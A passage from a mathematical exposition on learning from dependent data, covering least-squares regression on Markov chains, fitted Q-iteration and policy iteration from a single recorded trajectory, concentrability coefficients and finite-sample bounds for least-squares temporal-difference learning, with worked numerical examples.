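The martingale argument fails if the class does not contain the true regression function. Let $Y_t=f(X_t)$ on the two-state chain, with $f=\pm1$ as before, and fit a constant by least squares. The best constant is 0 and the fitted one is the average of the path, so the expected excess risk is the variance of that average, about $19/n$ instead of the $1/n$ for independent observations. The residual $W_t=f(X_t)$ is now partly predictable from the past. The problem is now to estimate a long-run average, and Banerjee and Alquier proved that dependence increases the error in that problem whatever the estimator.

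Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved lower bounds for linear regression with $d$ features, mixing time up to $\tau$ and residual variance $\sigma^2$:

- If the residual may depend on the state, no algorithm has a worst-case excess risk below a constant times $\tau\sigma^2d/n$, for $n$ large enough. Their proof constructs two chains that very probably produce identical data but have different best predictors.
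- If the noise is independent of the state, the bound is $\sigma^2d/n$, and an algorithm attains it up to logarithms.
- Without any noise, the worst-case excess risk still shrinks only like $(1-c/(\tau\kappa))^n$, where $1/\kappa$ bounds from below the mean square of the features in every direction and $c$ is a constant.

The noise-free bound shows that a burn-in of order $\tau\kappa$ steps is unavoidable, because the data contain no information about a direction the path has not yet visited. The choice of algorithm also matters, since stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size loses a factor of $\tau$ even when the noise is independent.

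A worst case over chains need not describe a given problem. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, drop the assumption that the class contains the truth, provided it is convex. They assume stationary β-mixing data and return to blocks, combined with Bernstein's inequality. For a class with $d$ parameters, the squared error of the fit relative to the best function $f^*$ in the class is, after a burn-in and with probability at least $1-4\delta$, at most a constant times

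$$\mathcal V\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}n.$$

For bounded data, $\mathcal V$ is the largest variance, over functions $g$ near zero in the class of differences, of

$$\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{t=1}^k W_t\,\frac{g(X_t)}{\|g\|},$$

where $W_t=Y_t-f^*(X_t)$ and $k$ is the block length. If the residuals are martingale differences, the cross terms vanish and mixing has no effect on $\mathcal V$. In the example with constants, $\mathcal V$ is close to 19. Mixing therefore enters the leading term exactly as far as it makes the products $W_tg(X_t)$ correlated over time.

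As in the realisable case, the proof needs a one-sided comparison of $\|g\|_n$ and $\|g\|$, and a bound on the supremum of $\frac1n\sum_tW_tg(X_t)$ minus its mean. Bernstein's inequality over blocks gives a term with $\mathcal V$ and a term with $k$ times the largest value of the function. Localisation alone does not make the latter negligible, because a function that is small in mean square may still be large somewhere. Ziemann and colleagues therefore require, for some $L$ and some $\eta$ between 0 and 1,

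$$\|g\|_\infty\le L\|g\|^\eta,$$

or a weaker version that allows unbounded functions. Brock and Nagler's condition for removing the coupling length is the case $\eta=1$. The slope-limited functions on $[0,1]$ satisfy it with $\eta=2/3$, by the calculation above.

The unwanted term is smaller than the main one at the relevant distance, $\|g\|$ of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, when $n$ exceeds roughly $d(Lk)^{2/\eta}$, ignoring constants and taking the noise to be of order 1. On the two-state chain, the blocks must be $k=89$ steps long at $\delta=0.05$. With $L=1$, the condition then requires about 7,900 steps per parameter if $\eta=1$, and 700,000 if $\eta=2/3$.

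### Beyond squared error

Both arguments expand a square, so they do not carry over directly to other losses. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers maximum likelihood estimation from $m$ independent trajectories of length $T$, assuming that the model is correct. Treating each trajectory as a single observation gives an effective sample size of $m$, and blocking gives $mT/k$. The paper obtains $mT$, up to logarithmic factors, without requiring the process to mix.

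Their proof first treats each trajectory as one observation after all. It bounds the squared *Hellinger distance* $\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ between the fitted and the true distribution of a whole trajectory by a multiple of $1/m$, times the logarithm of a covering number. Close to the true parameter $\theta^*$, this squared distance is approximately

$$\tfrac14(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\mathcal I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

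where $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information matrix of a trajectory. The information typically grows in proportion to $T$, and dividing by it supplies the missing factor. Much of the technical work goes into showing how large $m$ must be for the approximation to hold.

The two-state chain with an unknown switching probability $q$ shows why mixing has no role here. Whether the chain switches at one step is independent of whether it switches at any other, so the data amount to $m(T-1)$ independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, each with Fisher information $1/(q(1-q))\approx21$. The case studies include harder models, such as mixtures of two-state chains. Each trajectory from a mixture follows one of the chains throughout, so the dependence on early observations never dies out and β-mixing bounds do not apply.

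Least squares can also work with many trajectories when it fails with one. Consider a linear system $z_{t+1}=Az_t+w_t$ in $d$ dimensions, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. If the system is unstable, least squares on a single trajectory may never converge to the true $A$. With $m$ independent trajectories of length $T$, where $m$ is at least a constant times $d$, earlier work that Shekhtman and colleagues review obtains an expected squared error of order $\sigma^2d^2/(mT)$, weighted by the average covariance of the states.

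## Learning a policy from one recorded trajectory

Engineers often record a machine running under its existing controller and later try to design a better controller from the recording alone. We model the machine as a Markov decision process and the recording as one trajectory of $n$ transitions $(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1})$ produced by a behaviour policy $\pi_b$. We want to find a policy whose value is close to the best achievable, without running new experiments. Antos and colleagues proved what was, to their knowledge, the first guarantee for this problem that covers continuous state spaces. Their proof uses the block method, but it must bound a supremum over a larger class of functions than ordinary regression requires.

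### Regression on targets that come from the same data

*Fitted Q-iteration* starts from $Q_0=0$ and in round $k$ computes

$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Big(f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a')\Big)^2.$$

If $Q_{k-1}$ were a fixed function, this would be ordinary least squares, and the target would have mean $(\mathcal TQ_{k-1})(s_t,a_t)$ given $(s_t,a_t)$. So $Q_k$ estimates $\mathcal TQ_{k-1}$, and the rounds approximate repeated application of the Bellman operator. After $K$ rounds the algorithm returns the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the largest $Q_K$ in each state. *Fitted policy iteration* instead estimates the whole value function $Q^\pi$ of the current policy $\pi$ in each round, then switches to the greedy policy for that estimate.

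Both algorithms compute $Q_{k-1}$ from the same transitions they use in the regression. $Q_{k-1}$ therefore depends on the next states $s_{t+1}$ that appear in the new targets, and the noise in the targets no longer has mean zero. This is why the supremum runs over pairs of functions. With $N$ functions there are $N^2$ pairs, so $\log N$ becomes $2\log N$.

Repeated regression can fail even with unlimited data. In a standard example due to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, every reward is zero and both of two states lead to the second one. The class contains the functions with value $w$ at the first state and $2w$ at the second, including the true value function, $w=0$. If the data contain both states equally often, every target equals $2\gamma w$, and least squares returns the $w'$ that minimises $(w'-2\gamma w)^2+(2w'-2\gamma w)^2$, which is $1.2\gamma w$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the fitted values grow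 by about 19% every round.

Bellman completeness rules this out, because the regression function $\mathcal TQ_{k-1}$ then always belongs to the class. But enlarging the class can destroy completeness, since the class must then also contain the images of the new functions, as van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness*. They replace the maximum in the Bellman operator with a smoothed one, and weight each regression by how often the current policy would visit a state and action, discounting later visits. They show that this keeps the iteration stable near its solution without completeness. In the example, a run that starts in either state with equal probability spends 99.5% of its discounted time in the second state. With these weights, the update becomes $w'=0.991w$, so the values shrink to zero, as they should.

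### The bias of the squared Bellman error

To estimate $Q^\pi$ in fitted policy iteration, one might look for the $f$ that comes closest to solving $f=\mathcal T^\pi f$, by minimising the average of $(f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})))^2$. But the expected value of this square, given $s_t=s$ and $a_t=a$, is

$$\big(f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big)(s,a)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(r_t+\gamma f(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))\,\big|\,s,a\big).$$

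The variance depends on $f$, so minimisation favours functions that vary little from one state to the next. For example, on the two-state chain with reward $f_0=\pm1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the true values are $\pm9.17$. For a candidate $c f_0$, the squared Bellman error is $(0.109c-1)^2$ and the variance is $0.186c^2$. Their sum is smallest at $c=0.55$, so even an infinitely long path would give values of $\pm0.55$.

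Two independent next states for every state and action would remove the bias, but a recording contains only one. Antos and colleagues instead subtract a second squared error with the same variance in it. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the root mean square under the distribution of the data, they choose $f$ to minimise

$$\sup_{h\in\mathcal F}\Big(\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|^2-\|h-\mathcal T^\pi f\|^2\Big).$$

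On the sample, both terms use the same targets $r_t+\gamma f(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1}))$, so their variances cancel and the sample version is an unbiased estimate for each fixed $f$, $h$ and $\pi$. If the class contains $\mathcal T^\pi f$, the best $h$ makes the subtracted term zero and leaves the squared Bellman error. Otherwise the criterion is smaller than the squared Bellman error by the squared distance from $\mathcal T^\pi f$ to the class. On the two-state chain, where the class can contain every function, the minimiser is the correct $\pm9.17$.

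The sample version also divides each term by $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$, so that rarely chosen actions count as much as common ones. The behaviour policy must therefore take every action in every state with at least some fixed positive probability. For linear classes, the method is the same as the least-squares policy iteration of Lagoudakis and Parr, so the guarantee applies to that algorithm too.

### What greedy policies do to the function class

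The policy $\pi$ in round $k$ is greedy for an earlier estimate $Q'$, which also depends on the data. The proof therefore takes a supremum over three functions at once: the candidate $f$, the auxiliary $h$ and the earlier estimate $Q'$. The difficult part of the loss is

$$s\mapsto f\big(s,\arg\max_aQ'(s,a)\big).$$

With $M$ actions, $Q'$ divides the state space into $M$ regions, and the function above uses a different component of $f$ on each. Covering all such functions requires covering the possible partitions as well as the components. To do this, Antos and colleagues adapt a result by Andrew Nobel on regression trees.

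The boundaries between regions lie where one function overtakes another. They define the *VC-crossing dimension* $V_\times$ of a class as the VC dimension of the sets $\{s:f_1(s)\ge f_2(s)\}$, for $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the class. For a vector space of functions, it equals the number of features. Their bound contains an effective dimension

$$V=3MV_++M(M-1)V_\times,$$

where $V_+$ is the *pseudo-dimension*, the VC dimension of the regions below the functions' graphs. The term $3M$ counts one function per action for each of $f$, $h$ and the patchwork. With two actions and 10 linear features for each, the value function has 20 parameters but $V=80$.

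A class can be small by the usual measures and still have infinite crossing dimension. Antos and colleagues construct a sequence of smooth increasing functions on $[0,1]$, pair each with a copy that has a tiny wiggle added, and show that the resulting class has pseudo-dimension at most 3. However, a greedy policy depends only on which of two functions is larger, and the sign of the wiggle determines this no matter how small the wiggle is. Moving along the sequence gives any pattern of signs on any number of points, so the crossing dimension is infinite. Antos and colleagues left open whether a finite crossing dimension is necessary.

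Fitted Q-iteration does not have this problem. If two functions differ by at most $u$ for every action, their maxima over actions also differ by at most $u$, so a cover of the class gives a cover of the maxima. The analysis in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) needs only the pseudo-dimension, which grows by a factor of order $M\log M$ when one takes maxima.

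### From regression errors to a policy

Suppose each regression in fitted Q-iteration is off by at most $e$ at every state and action. The Bellman operator shrinks differences by $\gamma$, so the largest distance from $Q_k$ to the optimal value function $Q^*$ is at most $e$ plus $\gamma$ times the previous distance. Over many rounds this distance settles at no more than $e/(1-\gamma)$. A greedy policy for a function within $d$ of $Q^*$ gives up at most $2d$ at each step, which adds up to at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$ over the future. Discounting once more, because the loss starts only after the first action, we get a total of

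$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is $19{,}800\,e$. Antos and colleagues obtain the same factor for fitted policy iteration.

Regression controls the error only in mean square under the distribution $\nu$ of the recorded states, however, and a new policy may go where the recording seldom went. Let $\rho$ be the distribution under which we judge the final policy. Unrolling the rounds gives an upper bound in which the errors appear averaged over the states that some sequence of policies reaches $m$ steps after a start from $\rho$. Let $c(m)$ be the largest ratio between the probability of a state and action under such a sequence and its probability under $\nu$ with uniformly random actions. The concentrability coefficient is the weighted average

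$$C=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

The root-mean-square error then increases by a factor of at most $\sqrt C$. For a noisy system, where every transition spreads over much of the state space, $C$ is modest. If the density of the next state relative to $\nu$ never exceeds $D$ and there are $M$ actions, $C$ is at most $MD$. The factor $M$ arises because a policy may always take the same action, while the comparison distribution is uniform over the actions.

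Fast mixing doesn't make $C$ small. Suppose the states are $0,1,\dots,20$, and in each state one action moves up a state (or stays, at state 20) while the other returns to state 0. If the behaviour policy chooses at random, the chain returns to state 0 with probability ½ at each step, wherever it is, so its mixing time is at most 2. But it spends less than one step in a million at state 20, where a policy that always chooses the upward action would spend nearly all its time. At $\gamma=0.99$ the coefficient $C$ is over a million, and $\sqrt C$ is over a thousand. Effective sample sizes based on mixing don't reflect this, because they account for the dependence between observations but not for how rarely the path visits state 20.

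### Theorem 4 in numbers

Theorem 4 of Antos and colleagues assumes a compact state space, finitely many actions, bounded rewards and functions, and a finite crossing dimension. The recorded path must be stationary, with $\beta(k)\le\beta_0e^{-bk^\kappa}$. Let $R$ be the largest expected reward and $\pi_K$ the policy after $K$ rounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_K}\|_\rho\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt C\,\big(E+e_n\big)+\gamma^{K/2}R\Big),$$

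where, dropping constants,

$$e_n=\Big(\frac{(V\log n+\log(K/\delta))^{1+1/\kappa}}n\Big)^{1/4}.$$

The approximation error $E$ is the *total inherent Bellman error*. It combines how closely a function in the class can solve $f=\mathcal T^\pi f$ with how far $\mathcal T^\pi$ can move a function in the class outside it, in the worst case over greedy policies $\pi$.

If the effective dimension is $V=10$ and there are a million steps, with $K/\delta=100$ and $\kappa=1$, then $V\log n$ is 138 and $e_n\approx0.38$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no value exceeds 100. The bound is $19{,}800\times0.38\approx7{,}500$ even if $C=1$ and $E=0$, so it is vacuous. It would fall below 100 only at about $1.7\times10^{14}$ steps.

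These figures are also optimistic. Two actions with 10 features each would give $V=80$ and $e_n\approx1.05$. With two equally likely actions, one of the dropped constants multiplies $e_n$ by about 1,300, mostly because the squared errors are on the scale of the squared values. A path that mixes like the two-state chain ($b\approx0.105$) adds only a factor of 1.8.

The theorem shows that a single run of a fixed policy is enough to learn from, and that the error shrinks polynomially with the length of the run, down to a limit set by the class. Slow mixing affects only $e_n$, so a longer run makes up for it. Poor coverage increases $\sqrt C$, which also multiplies $E$, and more data does not reduce $E$.

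Reusing the data in every round loosens the bound very little. At $\gamma=0.99$ it takes about 2,000 rounds to bring the last term of the bound below 1, and the number of rounds appears in $e_n$ only through $\log K$. Even this logarithm is unnecessary, because the proof bounds a supremum over every possible earlier estimate $Q'$. One event of probability $1-\delta$ therefore covers all the rounds, and $\delta$ need not be divided among them. For a finite class, taking this supremum only doubles $\log N$. Van der Laan and Kallus instead use fresh data in each round of their analysis. The targets are then independent of the regression sample, so no supremum over targets is needed, but each of 2,000 rounds would have only 500 of the million steps.

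The exponent ¼ comes from applying Pollard's inequality to blocks, which bounds the supremum of the gaps in the squared error by something of order $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms. Taking the square root to get from the squared error to the error itself gives $n^{-1/4}$. Antos and colleagues thought this rate was an artefact of their proof, and a special case supports them. With $\gamma=0$ and a single action, the problem reduces to least squares on a mixing path. For this problem, their argument gives a squared error of order $1/\sqrt n$, while Barrera and Gobet obtain roughly $(\log n)/n$.

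### Independent transitions

The same choice between slow and fast rates arises when the transitions are independent draws. Munos and Szepesvári (2008) proved finite-sample bounds for fitted value iteration, a relative of fitted Q-iteration. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) use fitted Q-iteration to learn driving policies that must also satisfy constraints such as keeping to a lane. They report that the number of transitions required for accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$ as in the 2008 bound.

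Localisation explains a gain of this size. For a fixed $g$ in the class, let $y_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}g(s_{t+1},a')$ be the target. Under Bellman completeness, the class contains the regression function $\mathcal Tg$, so the excess loss (the squared loss of $f$ minus that of $\mathcal Tg$) satisfies the variance condition, and the squared regression error is of order $1/n$. We cannot use this condition if we bound the raw loss $(f-y_t)^2$ by its range, because the raw loss has a large variance even at $f=\mathcal Tg$.

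Suppose a complete class contains 1,000 functions with values in $[0,100]$, and take $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million independent transitions. Hoeffding's inequality for the raw loss, with a union bound over the million pairs of functions, bounds the root-mean-square error of every possible regression by 7.7. The Bernstein argument for the excess loss bounds it by 1.25. Both guarantees are vacuous once these bounds are multiplied by the factor of 19,800. To bring the final bound below 100, the Hoeffding version needs about $5\times10^{18}$ transitions, while the Bernstein version needs about $6\times10^{10}$.

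Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use local Rademacher complexity to extend the fast rate from finite classes to infinite ones. The localised class consists of differences $f-\mathcal Tg$ with small mean square. Completeness replaces the assumption of convexity or a correctly specified model used in ordinary regression.

### Why the exponent doubles on a path

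Lee and Ryu analyse the same algorithm with independent transitions and with a single β-mixing trajectory, so their results for the two settings can be compared directly. They study the undiscounted long-run average reward per step. Their main structural assumption is that the best average reward is the same from every starting state and satisfies a version of the Bellman equation. This holds for every *weakly communicating* process, which is one where, apart from states the process eventually leaves for good, some policy leads from any state to any other.

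Without a discount, repeated application of the Bellman operator may not converge. Suppose two states alternate with certainty and pay rewards $1$ and $-1$. Starting from zero, the iterates assign the first state the values $1,0,1,0,\dots$ and the second state the negatives. Lee and Ryu multiply the result of round $k$ by $k/(k+2)$, which pulls it back towards the starting point. The values for the first state are then

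$$\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac25,\ \tfrac25,\ \tfrac37,\ \tfrac37,\dots$$

and converge to the correct value of ½. In general, if every regression has root-mean-square error at most $e$, the average reward of the policy after $K$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\sqrt C\,\Big(\frac{8\|Q^*\|}{K+2}+\frac{2K}3\,e\Big),$$

where $C$ now bounds the ratio for every number of steps at once. For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, one needs about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and regression errors of order $\varepsilon^2$.

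The fitted functions can grow with each round, because nothing discounts the accumulated rewards. In an improved version, the algorithm subtracts the midpoint between the largest and smallest fitted values after each regression. This doesn't change the greedy policy, and it keeps the functions bounded. Up to logarithms, and with a complete class, the numbers of transitions that suffice are:

| Algorithm of Lee and Ryu | Independent transitions | One trajectory |
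|---|---|---|
| Values pulled towards zero | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $1/\varepsilon^{12}$ |
| The same, with the midpoint subtracted | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^8$ |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, the improved algorithm needs $10^8$ independent transitions or a trajectory of $10^{16}$ steps. Two lemmas in the paper show that this gap comes from how Lee and Ryu bound the regression error, not from the dependence between steps. For independent data, they apply Bernstein's inequality to the excess loss, and prove that its second moment is at most a constant times its mean. The squared regression error is then of order $1/n$. For the trajectory, they apply the block inequality of Antos and colleagues to the raw loss, which gives order $1/\sqrt n$.

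Setting the regression error equal to $\varepsilon^2$ gives the bottom row of the table, since $n^{-1/2}=\varepsilon^2$ means $n=1/\varepsilon^4$ and $n^{-1/4}=\varepsilon^2$ means $n=1/\varepsilon^8$. Without the midpoint step, the algorithm's functions can be as large as $K$, which multiplies the error by another factor of $1/\varepsilon$ and gives the top row. In that row, the trajectory bound is the square of the bound for independent transitions in every factor, including the size of the rewards and the concentrability coefficient. Mixing contributes only a constant and extra powers of logarithms, so the raw-loss argument would give $1/\varepsilon^8$ for independent transitions too.

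The fast rate also survives on a path. Return to the discounted problem with 1,000 functions, a complete class and values in $[0,100]$. For a fixed $g$, the noise

$$W_t=r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}g(s_{t+1},a')-(\mathcal Tg)(s_t,a_t)$$

has mean zero given everything up to $a_t$, however slowly the chain mixes. It lies in an interval of length 100, so it is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=50$. Let $\hat f_g$ be the least-squares fit to the targets built from $g$. The offset argument of Ziemann and Tu, with a union bound over the $N^2$ pairs, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $g$ in the class,

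$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big(\hat f_g-\mathcal Tg\big)(s_t,a_t)^2\le\frac{8\sigma^2\log(N^2/\delta)}n.$$

For a million steps and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error along the path is at most 0.58. The bound holds for every $g$ at once, so it also holds for a $g$ fitted to the same path in an earlier round.

Mixing matters when we pass from the path to the stationary distribution. The squared error has variance at most $100^2$ times its mean, so we can use Bernstein's inequality over blocks of length $k$ for this step, which adds a term of order $100^2\,k\log(N/\delta)/n$. With exponential mixing, $k$ grows only like $\log n$, so the squared error is still of order $1/n$ up to logarithms. The same reasoning in Lee and Ryu's setting would reduce $1/\varepsilon^8$ to about $1/\varepsilon^4$.

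In this argument, dependence worsens the rate only modestly, but its effect can be large at a given sample size. On a path of a million steps that mixes like the two-state chain, with blocks of about 130 steps, the block term is far larger than the path error of 0.58 squared. A process that rarely visits important states also needs many steps before the comparison holds at all.

More recent work weakens the mixing assumption. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) gives finite-sample guarantees under τ-mixing for deep Q-learning, which represents the value function by a neural network. τ-mixing measures how far, on average, one must move an observation to make it independent of the past, whereas β-mixing measures how often one must change it. Amorino and colleagues used the same idea when they coupled unbounded data.

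### When an action is a whole function

In radiotherapy, an action may be an entire map of beam intensities, and for a robot it may be a smooth movement. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, treat actions that are functions on $[0,1]$. Their data consist of $N$ independent trajectories of $T$ transitions each, and the β-mixing coefficients decay exponentially along each trajectory. Like Antos and colleagues, they reuse the data in every round. They define a single event on which every regression the algorithm could run is accurate, so on that event the regressions it does run are accurate, whichever they are.

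Coverage is the main obstacle. When actions are functions, they have no probability density in the ordinary sense, and every action a smooth policy chooses may lie at a positive distance from every recorded action. A concentrability coefficient is then infinite, so Lin and colleagues instead compare a fitted value function's error on the recorded actions with its error on the actions a smooth policy would choose.

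In the two-state example, the value function is linear in the action. The recorded actions vary by an amount of order $j^{-9/4}$ in the $j$-th direction of a suitable basis, while the components of smooth actions can be of order $j^{-2}$. A value function that is wrong only in direction $j$ then has an error of order $j^{-9/4}$ on the data and $j^{-2}$ at the policy's actions. The ratio of these errors, $j^{1/4}$, grows without bound, so no constant multiple of the first error bounds the second. But $j^{-2}$ is the $8/9$ power of $j^{-9/4}$, so a small error on the data still guarantees a small error at the policy's actions.

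With suitable tuning, the shortfall in value is of order $(NT)^{-2/9}$ up to logarithms, which shrinks slightly more slowly than the familiar $(NT)^{-1/4}$. At a million transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two rates give 0.046 and 0.032.

The theorem behind this rate also assumes that one step of the process multiplies the errors by at most $C_B$, with $\gamma C_B<1$. If the class contains two functions that differ by a constant, $C_B$ is at least 1, since averaging over the next state leaves a constant unchanged. At $\gamma=0.99$, $C_B$ must then lie between 1 and about 1.01, which few systems would satisfy. Lin and colleagues also prove a version for any finite $C_B$, but the errors can then accumulate from round to round.

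They tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum, with $\gamma=0.95$ and trajectories of 20 decisions, using a torque that varied within each decision interval instead of the usual constant one. As the number of transitions rose from 2,000 to 32,000, the average normalised value of the learned policies rose from 0.587 to 0.702, compared with a rise from 0.531 to 0.560 for constant torques. The learned actions were further from the recorded ones than fresh actions of the behaviour policy were, but the difference between the last two fitted neural networks was about as large at the learned actions as on the data. With kernel regression in place of neural networks, the ratio of the difference at the learned actions to the difference on the data grew with the sample size, so whether a recording covers a policy's actions depends on the function class as well as on the recording.

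## Estimating the value of one policy with temporal-difference methods

Each round of fitted policy iteration estimates the value function of the current policy. If the data come from running that same policy, the problem involves no maxima or greedy choices. With linear functions, we can also write the supremum in closed form, and the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

Under a fixed policy, the states form a Markov chain $X_1,X_2,\dots$ with stationary distribution $\mu$, and the value function $V$ satisfies $V(x)=r(x)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(X_{t+1})\mid X_t=x]$. We approximate $V$ by $V_\theta(x)=\langle\theta,\phi(x)\rangle$, where $\phi(x)\in\mathbb R^d$ is a feature vector.

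### A supremum that is a length

As with random signs and linear predictors earlier, the supremum over weight vectors with $|w|\le1$ is the length of a sum, and the $w$ that points along the sum attains it. For noise terms $W_t$,

$$\sup_{|w|\le1}\frac1n\sum_tW_t\langle w,\phi(X_t)\rangle=\Big|\frac1n\sum_tW_t\phi(X_t)\Big|.$$

If the $W_t$ are martingale differences with variance at most $\sigma^2$ given the past, the cross terms in the squared length again have mean zero. If also $|\phi|\le L$, the mean square of the supremum is at most $\sigma^2L^2/n$. This bound does not require covers, symmetrisation or mixing.

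The supremum of $u^\top Mw$ over unit vectors $u$ and $w$ is the largest singular value $\|M\|$, because for fixed $w$ the best $u$ points along $Mw$ and gives $|Mw|$. Let $\hat G=\frac1n\sum_t\phi(X_t)\phi(X_t)^\top$ be the sample Gram matrix and $G$ its average under $\mu$. Over unit vectors $u$ and $w$, the largest gap between the sample and true averages of $\langle u,\phi\rangle\langle w,\phi\rangle$ is $\|\hat G-G\|$.

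Mixing matters for this supremum, since each entry of $\hat G$ estimates a long-run average. The squared norm is at most the sum of the squared entries, and dependence multiplies the variance of each entry by at most $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. If $|\phi|^2\le d$, the mean square of $\|\hat G-G\|$ is at most

$$\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\cdot\frac{d^2}n.$$

### Least-squares temporal differences

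The *temporal difference* of $V_\theta$ at time $t$ is $r(X_t)+\gamma V_\theta(X_{t+1})-V_\theta(X_t)$. For the true value function, its average given $X_t$ is zero. A linear class may not contain that function, so we ask only that the temporal difference be uncorrelated with every feature. This gives a linear system $A\theta=b$ with

$$A=\mathbb E\big[\phi(X_t)\big(\phi(X_t)-\gamma\phi(X_{t+1})\big)^\top\big],\qquad b=\mathbb E\big[r(X_t)\phi(X_t)\big].$$

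*Least-squares temporal-difference learning* (LSTD) replaces both expectations with averages along the path and solves $\hat A\hat\theta=\hat b$. For linear classes, it coincides with the corrected Bellman-residual method of Antos and colleagues.

The system has a unique solution $\theta^*$ if $G$ is invertible, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and stationarity give $w^\top Aw\ge(1-\gamma)\,w^\top Gw$ for every $w$. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that the distance from $V_{\theta^*}$ to $V$ is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times the distance from $V$ to the class. At $\gamma=0.99$ that factor is 7.1. *Finite-sample analysis of Least Squares Temporal Differences*, by Munos, Lazaric and Ghavamzadeh, starts from this bound.

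Subtracting $\hat A\theta^*$ from both sides of the sample equation gives the estimation error:

$$\hat\theta-\theta^*=\hat A^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_t\delta_t\,\phi(X_t),$$

where $\delta_t$ is the temporal difference at $\theta^*$. So we need a bound on the length of the noise vector and a guarantee that $\hat A$ is not close to singular.

If the class contains $V$, then $\delta_t=\gamma\big(V(X_{t+1})-\mathbb E[V(X_{t+1})\mid X_t]\big)$ is a martingale difference. Otherwise $\delta_t$ also contains the *Bellman residual* $(\mathcal T^\pi V_{\theta^*}-V_{\theta^*})(X_t)$, a function of the current state. The product of this residual with each feature has mean zero under $\mu$ but not conditional on the past, so the products can add up over a slowly mixing path.

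On the two-state chain with reward $f=\pm1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the true values are $\pm9.17$. The table compares four sets of features at $n=100{,}000$. Errors are root mean squares under $\mu$, and the standard errors are accurate to first order.

| Features | Distance of $V_{\theta^*}$ from $V$ | Standard error, one path | Standard error, independent transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
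| $f$ and a constant | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| indicator of state A | 8.4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| constant | 9.17 | 1.38 | 0.32 |

With the constant feature alone, the estimate is 100 times the average reward, and dependence between samples multiplies the variance of an estimated long-run average by the familiar factor of 19. The indicator of A alone cannot represent the true value function either, but with this feature dependence does not increase the variance, because the Bellman residual is zero at A and the feature is zero at B.

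In the first two rows, a path works as well as independent transitions. Slow mixing still makes the problem harder because it makes the values larger. If the chain redrew its state at every step, the values would be only $\pm1$ and the standard error in the second row would be about 0.31.

### From the visited states to all states

Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2010), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Least-Squares Policy Iteration*, first bound the error at the states on the path, without using mixing. They treat functions as vectors of their values at $X_1,\dots,X_n$, with norm $\|\cdot\|_n$, and let $\hat\Pi$ be the projection onto the vectors that the class can produce. Their sample Bellman operator $\hat{\mathcal T}$ sends a vector $y$ to the vector with entries $r(X_t)+\gamma y_{t+1}$ for $t<n$ and last entry $r(X_n)$.

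Since $\hat{\mathcal T}$ shifts and discounts the entries, it multiplies distances by at most $\gamma$, and $\hat\Pi$ never increases them. Hence $\hat\Pi\hat{\mathcal T}$ has exactly one fixed point $\hat v$, even when $\hat G$ is singular. This small change to the last step of LSTD removes the invertibility problem on the sample.

Let $v$ be the vector of true values. By Pythagoras' theorem and the fixed-point property,

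$$\|v-\hat v\|_n^2=\|v-\hat\Pi v\|_n^2+\|\hat\Pi v-\hat v\|_n^2,\qquad \|\hat\Pi v-\hat v\|_n\le\|\hat\Pi(v-\hat{\mathcal T}v)\|_n+\gamma\|v-\hat v\|_n.$$

Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

$$\|v-\hat v\|_n\le\frac{\|v-\hat\Pi v\|_n}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}+\frac{\|\hat\Pi(v-\hat{\mathcal T}v)\|_n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The entries of $v-\hat{\mathcal T}v$ are martingale differences, apart from the last. The length of their projection is at most the length of the noise vector divided by $\sqrt{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $\hat G$. Azuma's inequality for each feature and a union bound then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the last term is at most

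$$\frac{\gamma V_{\max}L}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac d\nu}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2d/\delta)}n}+\frac1n\Big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ bounds the values and $L$ bounds each feature.

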